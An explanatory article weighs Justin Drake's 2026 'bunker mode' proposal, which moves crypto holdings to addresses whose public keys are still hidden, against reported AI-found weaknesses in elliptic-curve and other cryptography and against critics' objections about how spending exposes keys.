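# Would "bunker mode" protect crypto holders from AI attacks? The criticism of October 2026

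## What is bunker mode, and how is hiding a public key supposed to help?

Bunker mode is a plan for protecting cryptocurrency if someone finds a fast way to forge the digital signatures that control it. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain's development, proposed it on X on 7 October 2026. He feared that artificial intelligence might find a mathematical shortcut before quantum computers, the older worry, could do the same damage. Under the plan, holders keep their funds at addresses whose public keys have never appeared on the blockchain, and each time they spend, they move whatever remains to another such address. The plan requires no new cryptography because it relies on a feature Bitcoin has had since 2009. Most addresses contain a hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, of a public key, and the key itself stays hidden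 until its owner first uses it.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

A blockchain is a public ledger, copied across thousands of computers, that records which coins exist and what is needed to spend them. Coins are controlled with a pair of numbers instead of names and passwords. A wallet picks the first number, the private key, at random from about 2^256 possibilities and keeps it secret. It then uses the private key to compute the second number, the public key. To spend a coin, the wallet signs the transaction with the private key, and every computer on the network checks the signature with the public key. This lets the owner prove they know the private key without revealing it. Anyone else who learns the private key can produce equally valid signatures, so the network can't distinguish a thief from the owner, and no bank can reverse the payment.

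Ordinary Ethereum wallets and most Bitcoin wallets sign with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, on a curve called secp256k1. The curve consists of the solutions to y² = x³ + 7 in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime close to 2^256. A simple rule combines any two points on the curve into a third, and this is called adding them. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, found by adding together d copies of a fixed point G that everyone uses. The wallet can compute Q in a few hundred steps by repeatedly doubling G (to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on) and adding up the results it needs.

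Recovering d from Q is much harder. The best published general methods for ordinary computers take about 2^128 steps, a 39-digit number that is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. Cryptographers call this 128-bit security, and each bit lost halves the work. Drake uses the same figure for today's curves, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*.

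Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible. People trust the curves because mathematicians have looked for one for four decades and found none, outside some special families of curves. A large quantum computer could use an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 as a shortcut, and the industry calls the day such a machine arrives "q-day". The question of whether ordinary computers might have a shortcut too became more pressing in December 2026. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, read a warning from the US National Security Agency as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or significantly weaker than people thought. Writing for cryptography engineers, he named the curves P-256 and Curve25519 but not secp256k1, which is the same size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, agreed that systems are less secure than people had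 expected but thought "cracked" was the wrong word given what is publicly known.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. A wallet makes an ordinary Bitcoin address by hashing the public key with SHA-256, then hashing the result with RIPEMD-160, which produces 160 bits. It makes an Ethereum address by hashing the public key with Keccak-256 and keeping the last 160 bits.

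Stone (2026) points out in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that people often confuse the two kinds of mathematics, the hash and the curve. Someone who could reverse the hash would get a public key, but would still have to break the curve to get the private key. Bunker mode depends on the attacker not having the public key, since even a perfect method for turning public keys into private keys can't be used without one. The attacker would have to try one key after another until one hashed to the right 160 bits.

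### What the blockchain shows before and after a first payment

Suppose a holder has received 10 bitcoin in one payment at an ordinary hashed address and has never spent from it. Anyone can look up the amount, the date it arrived and the 160-bit hash of the public key on the blockchain, but the key itself does not appear there.

Now the holder pays someone 1 bitcoin. The transaction has to include the public key and a signature. Each computer on the network hashes the key, compares the result with the hash on record, and then uses the key to check the signature. Once the transaction is in a block, the key is there for good, for anyone to read. (It is already visible to the network in the interval between sending and confirmation.)

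A Bitcoin transaction spends the whole 10-bitcoin coin and creates new ones, with 1 bitcoin going to the recipient and the other 9, less a fee, returning as change. If the wallet sends the change back to the old address, its public key is already exposed. Bunker mode calls for sending the change to a new address every time, so that a hash still hides its public key. The exposed key then controls no coins, provided that none remain at the old address and nobody pays into it later.

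Ethereum works with account balances. An owner of 10 ether who pays out 1 still has about 9 in the same account, under the same address. The transaction does not include the public key separately, because any computer can calculate it from the signature. The first outgoing payment therefore exposes the key, while the remaining ether stays in the account by default. An Ethereum user who wants to follow Drake's advice must send at least one more transaction to move the rest. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, describes the ideal as moving the entire remaining balance to a new wallet in the same block as the payment.

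### Which addresses hide the key

A new address is not always a hidden one. Much depends on the format.

| Format | On the blockchain before any spending | After the first spend |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bitcoin outputs ("pay to public key") | The public key itself | The same key, plus a signature |
| Hashed Bitcoin addresses (starting with 1 or, in the newer style, bc1q) | A hash of the public key | The public key |
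| Bitcoin script addresses (starting with 3, or a longer bc1q), common for wallets with several signers | A hash of the spending conditions | The conditions, with the keys they list |
| Taproot addresses (starting with bc1p) | A public key | The same key, and usually a signature |
| Ordinary Ethereum accounts | A hash of the public key | A signature from which anyone can compute the key |

Taproot is the most recent of the Bitcoin formats in the table, and a careful user might take it for the safest. But its specification, BIP-341, by Pieter Wuille, Jonas Nick and Anthony Towns, puts a public key directly in the output, so moving coins to a new Taproot address does nothing to hide the key. The three reasoned that a hash of adequate length would take up about as much room as the key, and they considered hashing very weak protection against a break of the curve in any case. The disagreement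 over hiding keys is therefore some years older than Drake's post. Taproot wallets can sign with a different scheme, Schnorr, and Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, notes that Drake's warning was specifically about ECDSA. However, both schemes use the secp256k1 curve, and a general method for recovering private keys from public keys on that curve would defeat both.

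Stone cites a count by Rafael Schultze-Kraft, co-founder of the analytics firm Glassnode, who found about 6.26 million bitcoin at addresses with visible public keys. That is roughly 31% of the supply, up from 24.8% in early 2021. Only about 1.94 million of these are exposed because of the address format, and some 1.71 million of those are very old. The other 4.33 million, more than two thirds of the total, are exposed because people received coins at an address from which they had already spent. Owners who still have their keys could fix this by moving the coins once to a new address. The remaining 69% or so of all bitcoin is already behind hidden keys, and its owners could mostly carry on as before in bunker mode.

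### What Drake proposed

Drake had worked on scaling Ethereum, on how its computers reach agreement and, more recently, on defences against quantum computers. His post came the day after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. 채 (2026), in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*, gives a detailed account of his argument in Korean. Drake pointed to long-standing conjectures that had just been disproved, including one about 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. He also cited the disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which he called a warning shot. He concluded that human intuition about hard problems is worth little. If experts could be wrong about those conjectures, he reasoned, perhaps a 64-byte signature that nobody can forge was too good to be true. OpenAI reported no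 attack on blockchain cryptography, and Drake did not say that anyone had one.

He wrote that it was now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before q-day, "in the worst case in months not years". He defined a break as recovering a private key quickly, for example within a week, on hardware that already exists, such as a large cluster of graphics processors.

Some of the coverage left out Drake's caution. Wise wrote that Drake had predicted that AI "will" break elliptic curve cryptography within months, and that he saw the breakthrough as essentially inevitable. But Drake was describing a worst case, which one can prepare for while expecting something milder. The advice to migrate slowly and in an orderly way would be strange if he were forecasting a break within months, but it makes more sense as insurance against an outcome of unknown probability.

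The recommendation was a "controlled mass migration" to fresh addresses, starting with the largest holders. 채 reports that Drake named Binance, Bitbank, Robinhood, Bitfinex and Tether as companies that could strengthen their cold storage (keys kept on devices without an internet connection). He also referred holders to a list of exposed Bitcoin keys that Project Eleven maintains. After the first move, anyone who signs a transaction should send the remaining funds to another fresh address. That address can come from the same seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet generates all its keys, so users would not have to buy a new device or write down a new backup.

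Drake told people not to hurry because he thought a rushed migration would do more harm than good. He treated bunker mode as temporary. He said that leaving it safely would require "post-AI cryptography", and he promised to push for it on Ethereum's development roadmap.

### Why hashes, and why Satoshi's coins

While the coins stay where they are, the plan relies on the hash instead of the curve. This is worthwhile only if the hash is less likely to fail. Drake's reason for thinking so is that elliptic curves have a rich algebraic structure, which a clever attack might use, whereas the designers of hash functions try to leave as little structure as they can. Points on a curve can be added like numbers, mathematicians can count them efficiently, and maps called pairings connect some curves to other number systems. In the 1990s, pairings did make certain special curves unsafe, though secp256k1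 is not one of them. It does have an extra symmetry that speeds up calculation, and EconoTimes reports that this may increase its exposure.

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, rejected the comparison, saying in remarks quoted by Torpey that hash functions have historically been broken more than elliptic curves. He is right about the record, but it is less relevant to bunker mode than it seems. The breaks that forced engineers to retire the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 were collisions, in which researchers constructed two inputs with the same hash. To uncover a hidden key, an attacker has to start from a given hash and find an input that produces it. That is much harder, and no practical attack of this kind is publicly known even against MD5 or SHA-1. Drake's preference for hashes therefore seems reasonable by the field's standards of caution, although an argument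 about where a shortcut might lie is not evidence that one exists.

Drake offered smaller holders another consolation, which he called "Satoshi's shield". About 20,000 early addresses, generally attributed to Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto, hold 50 bitcoin each, or about a million in total, and all of their public keys are exposed. A thief with a new and expensive method would probably target these addresses first, and the theft would warn everyone else.

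This may explain a threshold that Drake gave in December. According to EconoTimes, he said that moving to a new address could improve protection for custodians and for holders with more than about $10 million or 50 bitcoin. Anyone with less than 50 bitcoin at an exposed address is a less valuable target than any of those 20,000. But the shield works only while keys are slow to recover. If each key takes a large cluster a week, the attacker has to choose and will start with the richest addresses, but the order hardly matters once keys can be recovered quickly. An attacker might also prefer to avoid the most closely watched coins and steal quietly elsewhere. The news site Bitcoin.com, which 채 cites, said that the shield guarantees nothing to small wallets.

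### Old advice under a new name

Many Bitcoin users found the proposal familiar. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter for *Bitcoin Magazine*, wrote in a post that Torpey quotes, "Only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'." Satoshi had written in October 2008, before the network existed, that "a new key pair should be used for each transaction". In the passage, which Wise quotes, the purpose was privacy, because new keys would stop observers from linking payments to a common owner. Hiding the key from a future codebreaker was a side benefit. Most Bitcoin wallets now generate a new address for change automatically, and the custody company BitGo told Drake that it had offered "bunker mode" since 2013.

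The jibe is half right. For a Bitcoin user with good habits, Drake's advice adds little beyond a reason to avoid Taproot. But 4.33 million bitcoin are held at reused addresses, which suggests that eighteen years of the same advice have had limited effect. On Ethereum, the advice conflicts with how people use the system. An Ethereum address is a lasting account that its owner uses repeatedly to receive and send, so an active user's key is almost certainly exposed already.

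Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied on the day of the post. He took the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and thought it good practice to keep funds at an address that has never sent a transaction, if that is easy to do. But he did not recommend rushing to move funds, and he said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. Drake had also warned against haste, so the two were closer than some headlines implied. They differed mainly over whether the industry should start organising a mass migration now.

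Buterin also warned about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the leading schemes against quantum computers. He saw a substantial chance that the next two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken their concrete security, although most people, he wrote, had assumed that lattices and hashes would stay safe while elliptic curves broke. 채 reports that his warning covered ML-DSA, the signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, and links it to Ethereum's move towards designs that rely on hashes alone. If Buterin is right, hashes, which bunker mode uses to hide public keys, are also the most promising basis for a replacement for ECDSA.

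Others were much more critical. Lindell called the warning fear-mongering and said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a coming break. He added that a general break of public-key cryptography would affect far more than Bitcoin, including bank websites and software updates. Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the Bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, complained that Drake had not shown which part of the mathematics was weakening. Adam Back, the cryptographer who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, dismissed the post as a "fud-burger" ("FUD" is short for fear, uncertainty and doubt). Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly objected to the remedy because moving coins protects them only until they are moved again. He wanted networks to prepare a backup signature.

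## Is there evidence that AI can break wallet signatures?

By 8 December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a way to recover private keys on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use. But since October, Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed that their researchers found mathematical weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and unnamed sources had told *The New York Times* that the problem was in elliptic curves.

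These findings bear only on Lindell and Hamilton's objection that Drake had not shown any danger to wallets. Qureshi made a separate objection, that hiding keys would not help for long even if the danger were real. Even if the December findings had proved Drake right about the danger, bunker mode might still be a poor defence.

### What each side had to go on in October

Lindell supported his claim of "no evidence whatsoever" by arguing, in Stone's summary, that an AI that proves hard theorems has not shown that it can compute a private key from a public one, the specific problem on which ECDSA rests. Mathematical talent helps only if there is a shortcut to find. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, made the narrower point that no credible published research had undermined ECDSA's mathematics. Both were right about the public record at the time.

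Drake did not dispute the record, but he questioned how much it should reassure people. Four decades of failed human attempts are weaker evidence that a machine would also fail, because it can try far more ideas. OpenAI's release of 6 October had just shown what such a machine could do.

That inference deserves some weight, though probably less than Drake gave it. A list of solved problems does not show how many others the model tried and failed to solve. Of Drake's examples, 3SUM is the closest to wallet security, because it concerns how fast a computer can solve a problem. But computers could already solve 3SUM for long lists, and the conjecture was only that no method could be substantially faster than the standard one. Computers cannot feasibly find a private key at all, and a similar speedup might well not change that.

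Some specialists nevertheless shared Drake's unease. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that "we might lose public key cryptography", meaning the family of methods that pair a public key with a private one, but he had no attack to show either.

The older worry about quantum computers had much firmer support. In March, Google's quantum researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could break Bitcoin's curve in minutes. Wise notes that Drake was a co-author. No existing machine has nearly that many qubits, but the algorithm is known and engineers can measure how far they have to go. The computers for an AI attack already existed, but nobody could point to an algorithm for them to run.

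On 16 October Anthropic announced that its model Claude had worked out how the US government's standard elliptic curves came about in the late 1990s, a long-running mystery. Anthropic wrote that the result was "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness" in the curves, and Bitcoin does not use those curves. Five days later Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, mistakenly took the announcement as evidence that leading models could "probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems".

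### What AI had already weakened

Better evidence had been public since the summer, though it concerned other systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described attacks that the company's researchers had developed with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. These attacks were on the algorithms themselves, whereas the faults that the model had found in cryptographic software a few months earlier were mistakes in implementing sound algorithms.

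The more serious result concerned HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard for resisting quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, over two rounds of NIST's selection process. An Anthropic researcher who knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices then had several copies of the model work on it together. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the copies found a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not known whether anyone could find one.

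The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore their original security, and small keys were much of the scheme's appeal. The attack does not work on other lattice schemes.

The other main result concerned AES, the cipher that encrypts most of the world's data. The version the researchers studied scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need to get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages that the attacker had chosen, which Anthropic called completely impractical.

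The July results affected no system in use, since nobody had deployed HAWK and nobody encrypts with seven rounds of AES. Bourdon's October statement is therefore consistent with them. The researchers also reported gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. These gains are relevant because bunker mode relies on hashes, but a tenfold gain removes fewer than four bits of security, and neither function hides the keys of ordinary Bitcoin or Ethereum wallets.

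The way the AES result was obtained gives some support to Drake's view of expert intuition. At first the model produced no serious attempt, only a reply that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", which a human specialist might also have said. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. But the result was a modest advance of the kind cryptographers have been making against AES for years.

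Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. Anthropic also gave US officials and companies copies before publishing. The public therefore learns of attacks at least weeks after the laboratories do, so the lack of a published attack is less reassuring than it sounds.

### The December disclosures

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of US national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a notice quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency gave the new reason that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems currently in use. It wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant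 threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

In a separate, calmer statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", as EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported. The two texts are compatible. Military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted material to read later. An attack that is still too expensive for most purposes could therefore be serious for national security networks without being an emergency for the public. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, added that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

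The NSA's main reason for hurrying is that spies can record encrypted messages and decrypt them later. This does not apply directly to wallets, because a signature only has to resist forgery until the owner moves the coins to something safer. The danger for coin holders is that an attack comes before their network offers a safer option, or that they hear about it too late.

Neither of the American texts named an algorithm. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that officials had briefed him and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised assuming that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older public-key method, needed replacing. He knew more than he could say, but this planning rule does not establish that both systems had failed. British officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

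According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), Drake had expected the risk from ordinary computers to arrive in 2027 or 2028. On 3 December he went further than anyone else, asserting that AI had already found an improved classical attack on elliptic curves, meaning one that needs no quantum computer. The details come from Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the news site Unchained. Drake said secp256k1 could "no longer be considered unconditionally safe", although its safety was never unconditional. He estimated that its security might drop from 128 bits to about 85, called his figures "speculative best guesses", and conceded that nobody had disclosed how long the attack takes to run.

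Jonas Nick, who helped design Taproot, replied that the evidence of a break in 256-bit curves was "very thin". He had a strong case at the time, because the public evidence consisted of a government notice that named no system, alarm from people who had been briefed, and inferences that outsiders such as Drake and Valsorda drew from both.

Two days later the companies confirmed part of the story. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two firms, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", which rules out programming errors, and confirmed that the government's announcement of 2 December had referred to them. They also said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum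 standards. The firms named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

Two competing companies and two governments say the weaknesses are real, and the companies are paying to speed up their own migrations. This establishes that the weaknesses exist, but not whether they affect wallets.

Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) carries an account by the crypto news site Decrypt of a *New York Times* report from 7 December. People familiar with the matter described "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography, which Anthropic found in October and OpenAI largely replicated in November. Some of them said that the attack was not merely theoretical and needed no quantum computer. But the newspaper could not determine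 how severe the weakness was, and one source said that it appeared to affect only a weaker version of the technology. That last remark matters most for wallets, but it is also the hardest to rely on, because it comes from a single unnamed person and nobody has said publicly what "weaker" means.

Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, notes that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain website-certificate keys on the curve P-256 from 15 March 2027. P-256 is the same size as secp256k1, so this is perhaps the closest thing to a public hint about wallet-sized curves. The hint is faint, because Google cited only "increased urgency" and could be acting as a precaution. The Ethereum Foundation has declared another curve, BN254, insecure, but ordinary wallets do not sign with it. According to Stone, no lab, agency or Bitcoin developer has shown an attack on secp256k1.

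### What 43 lost bits would mean

Drake's estimate of a fall from 128 bits to 85 has spread more widely than his caveats. Each lost bit halves the work, so losing 43 bits would reduce it by a factor of 2^43, or about 8.8 trillion. The attack would still take 2^85 steps, a 26-digit number.

The same arithmetic puts the estimate beside Anthropic's results from July:

| System | Bits lost | Work falls by a factor of | Basis |
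|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, smallest version | 26 (from 64 to 38) | About 67 million | Published attack with working code |
| AES cut from ten rounds to seven | About 8 to 10 | 200 to 800 | Published paper |
| secp256k1 | 43 (from 128 to about 85) | About 8.8 trillion | Drake's guess |

The largest number has the least evidence behind it. It may be a reasonable guess by a well-informed person, but nobody outside the laboratories can check it, and Drake did not present it as a measurement. A count of steps also doesn't show how long the work would take or how much it would cost, because both depend on what each step involves, which nobody has made public.

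Even if the estimate were exactly right, a weaker curve would not by itself let anyone steal coins. Cryptographers call any improvement on the best known attack a weakness, even when the new attack is useless in practice, as with seven-round AES. To take coins, a thief would need a method that works on secp256k1, the resources to carry it out, and the public key of an address holding enough to cover the cost. In October, Drake defined a break as recovering a key in about a week on existing hardware, a much stricter standard than a fall in the security level. Nothing made public since then meets it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) similarly said on 8 December that the reported finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin.

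Officials also doubt that ordinary criminals could use the discovery soon. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that such attacks would "continue to be the domain of national security". American officials worry mainly that a state such as China could use enormous computing resources to find the same weakness and read data it has stolen over the past 15 years. How likely that is depends partly on whether OpenAI made its discovery without help from Anthropic, which is unclear from the public accounts. The companies say they made their findings separately, but the *Times* reported that OpenAI largely replicated Anthropic's. If OpenAI succeeded within weeks without any hint from Anthropic, other laboratories may soon succeed too, but its speed is weaker evidence of that if it knew there was something to find.

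### Which October claims have held up

Lindell's "no evidence whatsoever" is no longer true of elliptic curves in general. There is still no published attack on secp256k1, but there is now indirect reason for concern, which there was not when he spoke. His statement may have been out of date within days. Anthropic reportedly made its discovery that same month, but outsiders cannot tell which came first because the companies are withholding the exact dates. His distinction between proving theorems and breaking ECDSA is still logically sound, but it looks like a much weaker reason to expect that AI's mathematical skill would not carry over to cryptography in use.

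Bourdon's claim is still literally correct, since the discovery is unpublished, but it is no longer very reassuring. In October it was reasonable to assume that anyone who found a serious flaw would eventually publish it. Since then, according to the *Times*, the NSA has asked both companies to confine further cryptography research to small teams that work closely with the agency. We would now expect the laboratories to stay silent whether or not secp256k1 has a serious flaw. Hamilton's complaint that Drake could not say which part of the mathematics was weakening also still applies to the wallet curve, although the people who could answer it are deliberately keeping quiet.

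Green's fear looks too broad so far. NIST's post-quantum standards are also public-key cryptography, and the companies say their findings do not affect those standards. This does not rule out Buterin's narrower warning about lattices, which covered the next two years. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November, and Basis Desk describes the attack in them as one for quantum computers. The joint statement treats that work as unrelated to the weaknesses in current systems.

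Drake was right to warn that a classical weakness in elliptic curves was worth preparing for, when most of his critics saw no reason to prepare. Credible reports of such a weakness appeared within two months. His more specific claim, that the danger extends to the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets, still rests on his own estimate. The evidence now justifies treating a break of secp256k1 as a real risk, but it is not enough to predict when one might happen.

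## When does a hidden key stop being hidden?

Bunker mode stops working once the public key is exposed. An owner reveals the key by spending, but sometimes another party has had it from the start.

Critics raised both problems in October. Haseeb Qureshi said that a fresh address protects coins only while they stay there. Eli Ben-Sasson, co-founder of the Ethereum scaling company StarkWare, added that owners would need new kinds of wallets before they could use the coins again. Zach Herbert, who runs the hardware-wallet maker Foundation (unrelated to the Ethereum Foundation), objected that a wallet app or another third party may already have the data needed to derive the supposedly hidden keys. All three were right about how wallets work, but how much these problems damage Drake's plan depends on how long an attack takes and how each owner has set up their wallet.

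### Why spending gives the key away

Spending coins has to reveal the public key because nobody can check a signature against a hash. A bank could check a customer's secret in private. A blockchain has no trusted party to do this, so every computer on the network can see anything that one of them needs to see.

The key also becomes public before the payment is final. A wallet broadcasts the signed transaction, which waits in a public queue, the mempool, until someone adds it to a block. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual wait at about ten minutes on Bitcoin, 12 seconds on Ethereum and 400 milliseconds on Solana. This is the March paper from Google's quantum researchers that Drake co-wrote.

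The Bitcoin figure is an average. Miners find blocks at random, so the standard deviation is also about ten minutes. Even with no queue, roughly one wait in seven lasts more than 20 minutes and one in twenty more than half an hour. When the network is congested, a transaction can wait for days.

While a transaction waits to enter a block, the coins are still at the old address and their key is public. Bunker mode can't prevent this. The broadcast exposes the key even if the transaction never makes it into a block. Anyone who was monitoring the network may have kept the key, although the blockchain will still show an address that has never spent anything.

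### Two wallets

The holder described earlier pays 1 bitcoin from a single coin of 10 and sends the change to a fresh address. Both transfers are part of the same transaction, so neither can happen without the other, and a new hash protects the change once the network confirms the transaction.

Until then, however, all 10 bitcoin depend on the exposed key, including the 9 that the holder wanted to keep. A worried holder could keep 1 bitcoin at each of ten addresses and expose only one or two keys per payment. But splitting the original coin is itself a spend that exposes its key, so the holder would have to do it before a fast attack exists.

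The result is worse if the 10 bitcoin arrived as ten separate payments to the same address, because the blockchain then records them as ten coins. A wallet that has to pay 1 bitcoin plus a fee may spend two of them and leave the other eight behind a key that is now exposed, even if it sends the change to a fresh address. Babbush and colleagues warn about this case. The rule for Bitcoin users is therefore to empty the old address completely, which is stricter than the usual advice about change. An address that has never been spent from can keep receiving payments without exposing its key.

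On Ethereum the same precaution takes more work. Suppose an account holds 10 ether and three other kinds of token, and the owner pays someone 1 ether. Signing the payment exposes the key, and about 9 ether and all the other tokens are still in the account.

A separate program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, keeps the balances of each token. An ordinary transaction can give only one instruction, so the owner has to sign three more transactions to move the tokens and a fourth to move the ether. The ether should go last because it pays the fees. Ethereum processes an account's transactions in numbered order, so if one gets stuck, the later ones have to wait.

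| Step | What the exposed key still controls afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pay someone 1 ether | About 9 ether and three tokens |
| Move the first token | About 9 ether and two tokens |
| Move the second token | About 9 ether and one token |
| Move the third token | About 9 ether |
| Move the remaining ether | Nothing the owner has left there |

All five transactions could fit into one block, the ideal Wise describes, but the owner can't guarantee it. A recent Ethereum upgrade, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account act temporarily as a smart contract, so a wallet that supports the feature can bundle the payment and all the transfers into one transaction. More simply, the owner could keep two accounts, one with a modest balance for everyday use and one that holds savings and never signs anything.

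Some of what people have on Ethereum is difficult or impossible to transfer, though. Babbush and colleagues mention positions in lending and trading applications, a record of past votes, and the value of having one stable address that others recognise. An ordinary Ethereum address comes directly from its public key, so the owner can't change the key without abandoning the account and starting another. The paper calls the resulting exposure "systemic" and concludes that, without an upgrade to the whole network, users cannot remove it by changing their behaviour. Among the 1,000 largest accounts, those that had already sent a transaction held about 20.5 million ether.

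Drake put his name to that conclusion in March, and in October he asked users to change their behaviour. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the same paper acknowledges that people can rotate addresses if they give up the advantages of a lasting account. Rotation works reasonably well for savings, badly for an account that its owner uses every day, and hardly at all for an exchange's "hot wallet", an internet-connected account that signs customers' withdrawals around the clock.

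Hiding the owner's key also doesn't protect money that the owner has deposited in an application whose own cryptography is weak. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, which pools deposits so that outsiders can't trace them, to withdraw their funds (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation said that today's computers could attack the cryptographic system behind Tornado Cash, but that ordinary wallets were safe. The March paper had already listed Tornado Cash among the systems that depend on fixed public values, which users can't hide.

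### A week or nine minutes

Qureshi's objection leaves out how long the attack takes. If recovering a private key takes a week, an owner who empties the address each time they spend will have moved everything long before the thief has the key. If it takes a few seconds, the thief may have the key while the owner's transaction is still waiting to be confirmed.

Babbush and colleagues base much of their analysis on this difference. They call an attack "at-rest" if it targets keys that have long been public, which gives the attacker days or more, and "on-spend" if it has to succeed between a transaction's broadcast and its confirmation. Whether the first quantum computers could carry out an on-spend attack depends on their hardware. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms perform each basic operation about 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting ones, and the researchers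 do not expect the slower machines to be capable of on-spend attacks.

The researchers estimate that a fast, superconducting machine would take about nine minutes per key. An attack on a Bitcoin spend would then succeed slightly less than 41% of the time, because that is how often the next block takes longer than nine minutes to arrive. The same machine would succeed less than 3% of the time against Litecoin, where blocks come every two and a half minutes, and less than once in 8,000 attempts against Dogecoin, where they come every minute. The researchers think early machines are unlikely to catch Ethereum transactions at all.

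These percentages are based on the assumptions that the attacker sees the key almost at once and can always get a competing transaction accepted, both of which favour the thief. They also assume an empty queue, which favours the owner. The researchers expect the nine minutes to shrink as algorithms improve and machines get larger, so the 41% could rise.

The estimates, combined with Drake's definition of a break, imply the following for an owner who empties the address every time they spend.

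| Time to recover one key | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| A week (Drake's example in October) | Protected, unless the transaction is stuck for days | Protected, if the owner moves everything within a day or two |
| Nine minutes (fast quantum computer) | Just under a 41% risk at each spend | Probably protected, if everything leaves within a minute or so |
| A second or two | Not protected while spending | Not protected while spending |

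In every row, coins stay safe behind a hidden key but not if left behind an exposed one. The middle row is slightly ironic because Bitcoin users can keep their keys hidden more easily, but Ethereum users expose theirs for a much shorter time when they spend.

Bitcoin users can shorten the wait by paying a higher fee, which encourages miners to include a transaction sooner. Babbush and colleagues think a high enough fee would probably protect any transaction if a key takes more than 30 minutes or an hour to recover. Some miners accept transactions directly, which keeps them out of the public queue, and Ethereum has similar private channels. The owner then has to trust whoever receives the transaction. The network also occasionally replaces one block with another, and a key in the discarded block may become public before the payment is final.

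Drake's week is at least 168 times as long as that limit of 30 minutes to an hour. In the scenario he described in October, bunker mode therefore still protects coins when they are spent, and Qureshi's objection is too strong. The March paper gives much the same advice for slow quantum computers. If those arrive first, it says, the first response can be a "rigorous elimination of public key reuse" rather than new cryptography. It recommends that Bitcoin users take a new address for every transaction and avoid Taproot, which amounts to bunker mode. It also says that this would give careful users only "a modicum of quantum safety", and that the broader Bitcoin community would probably find it insufficient.

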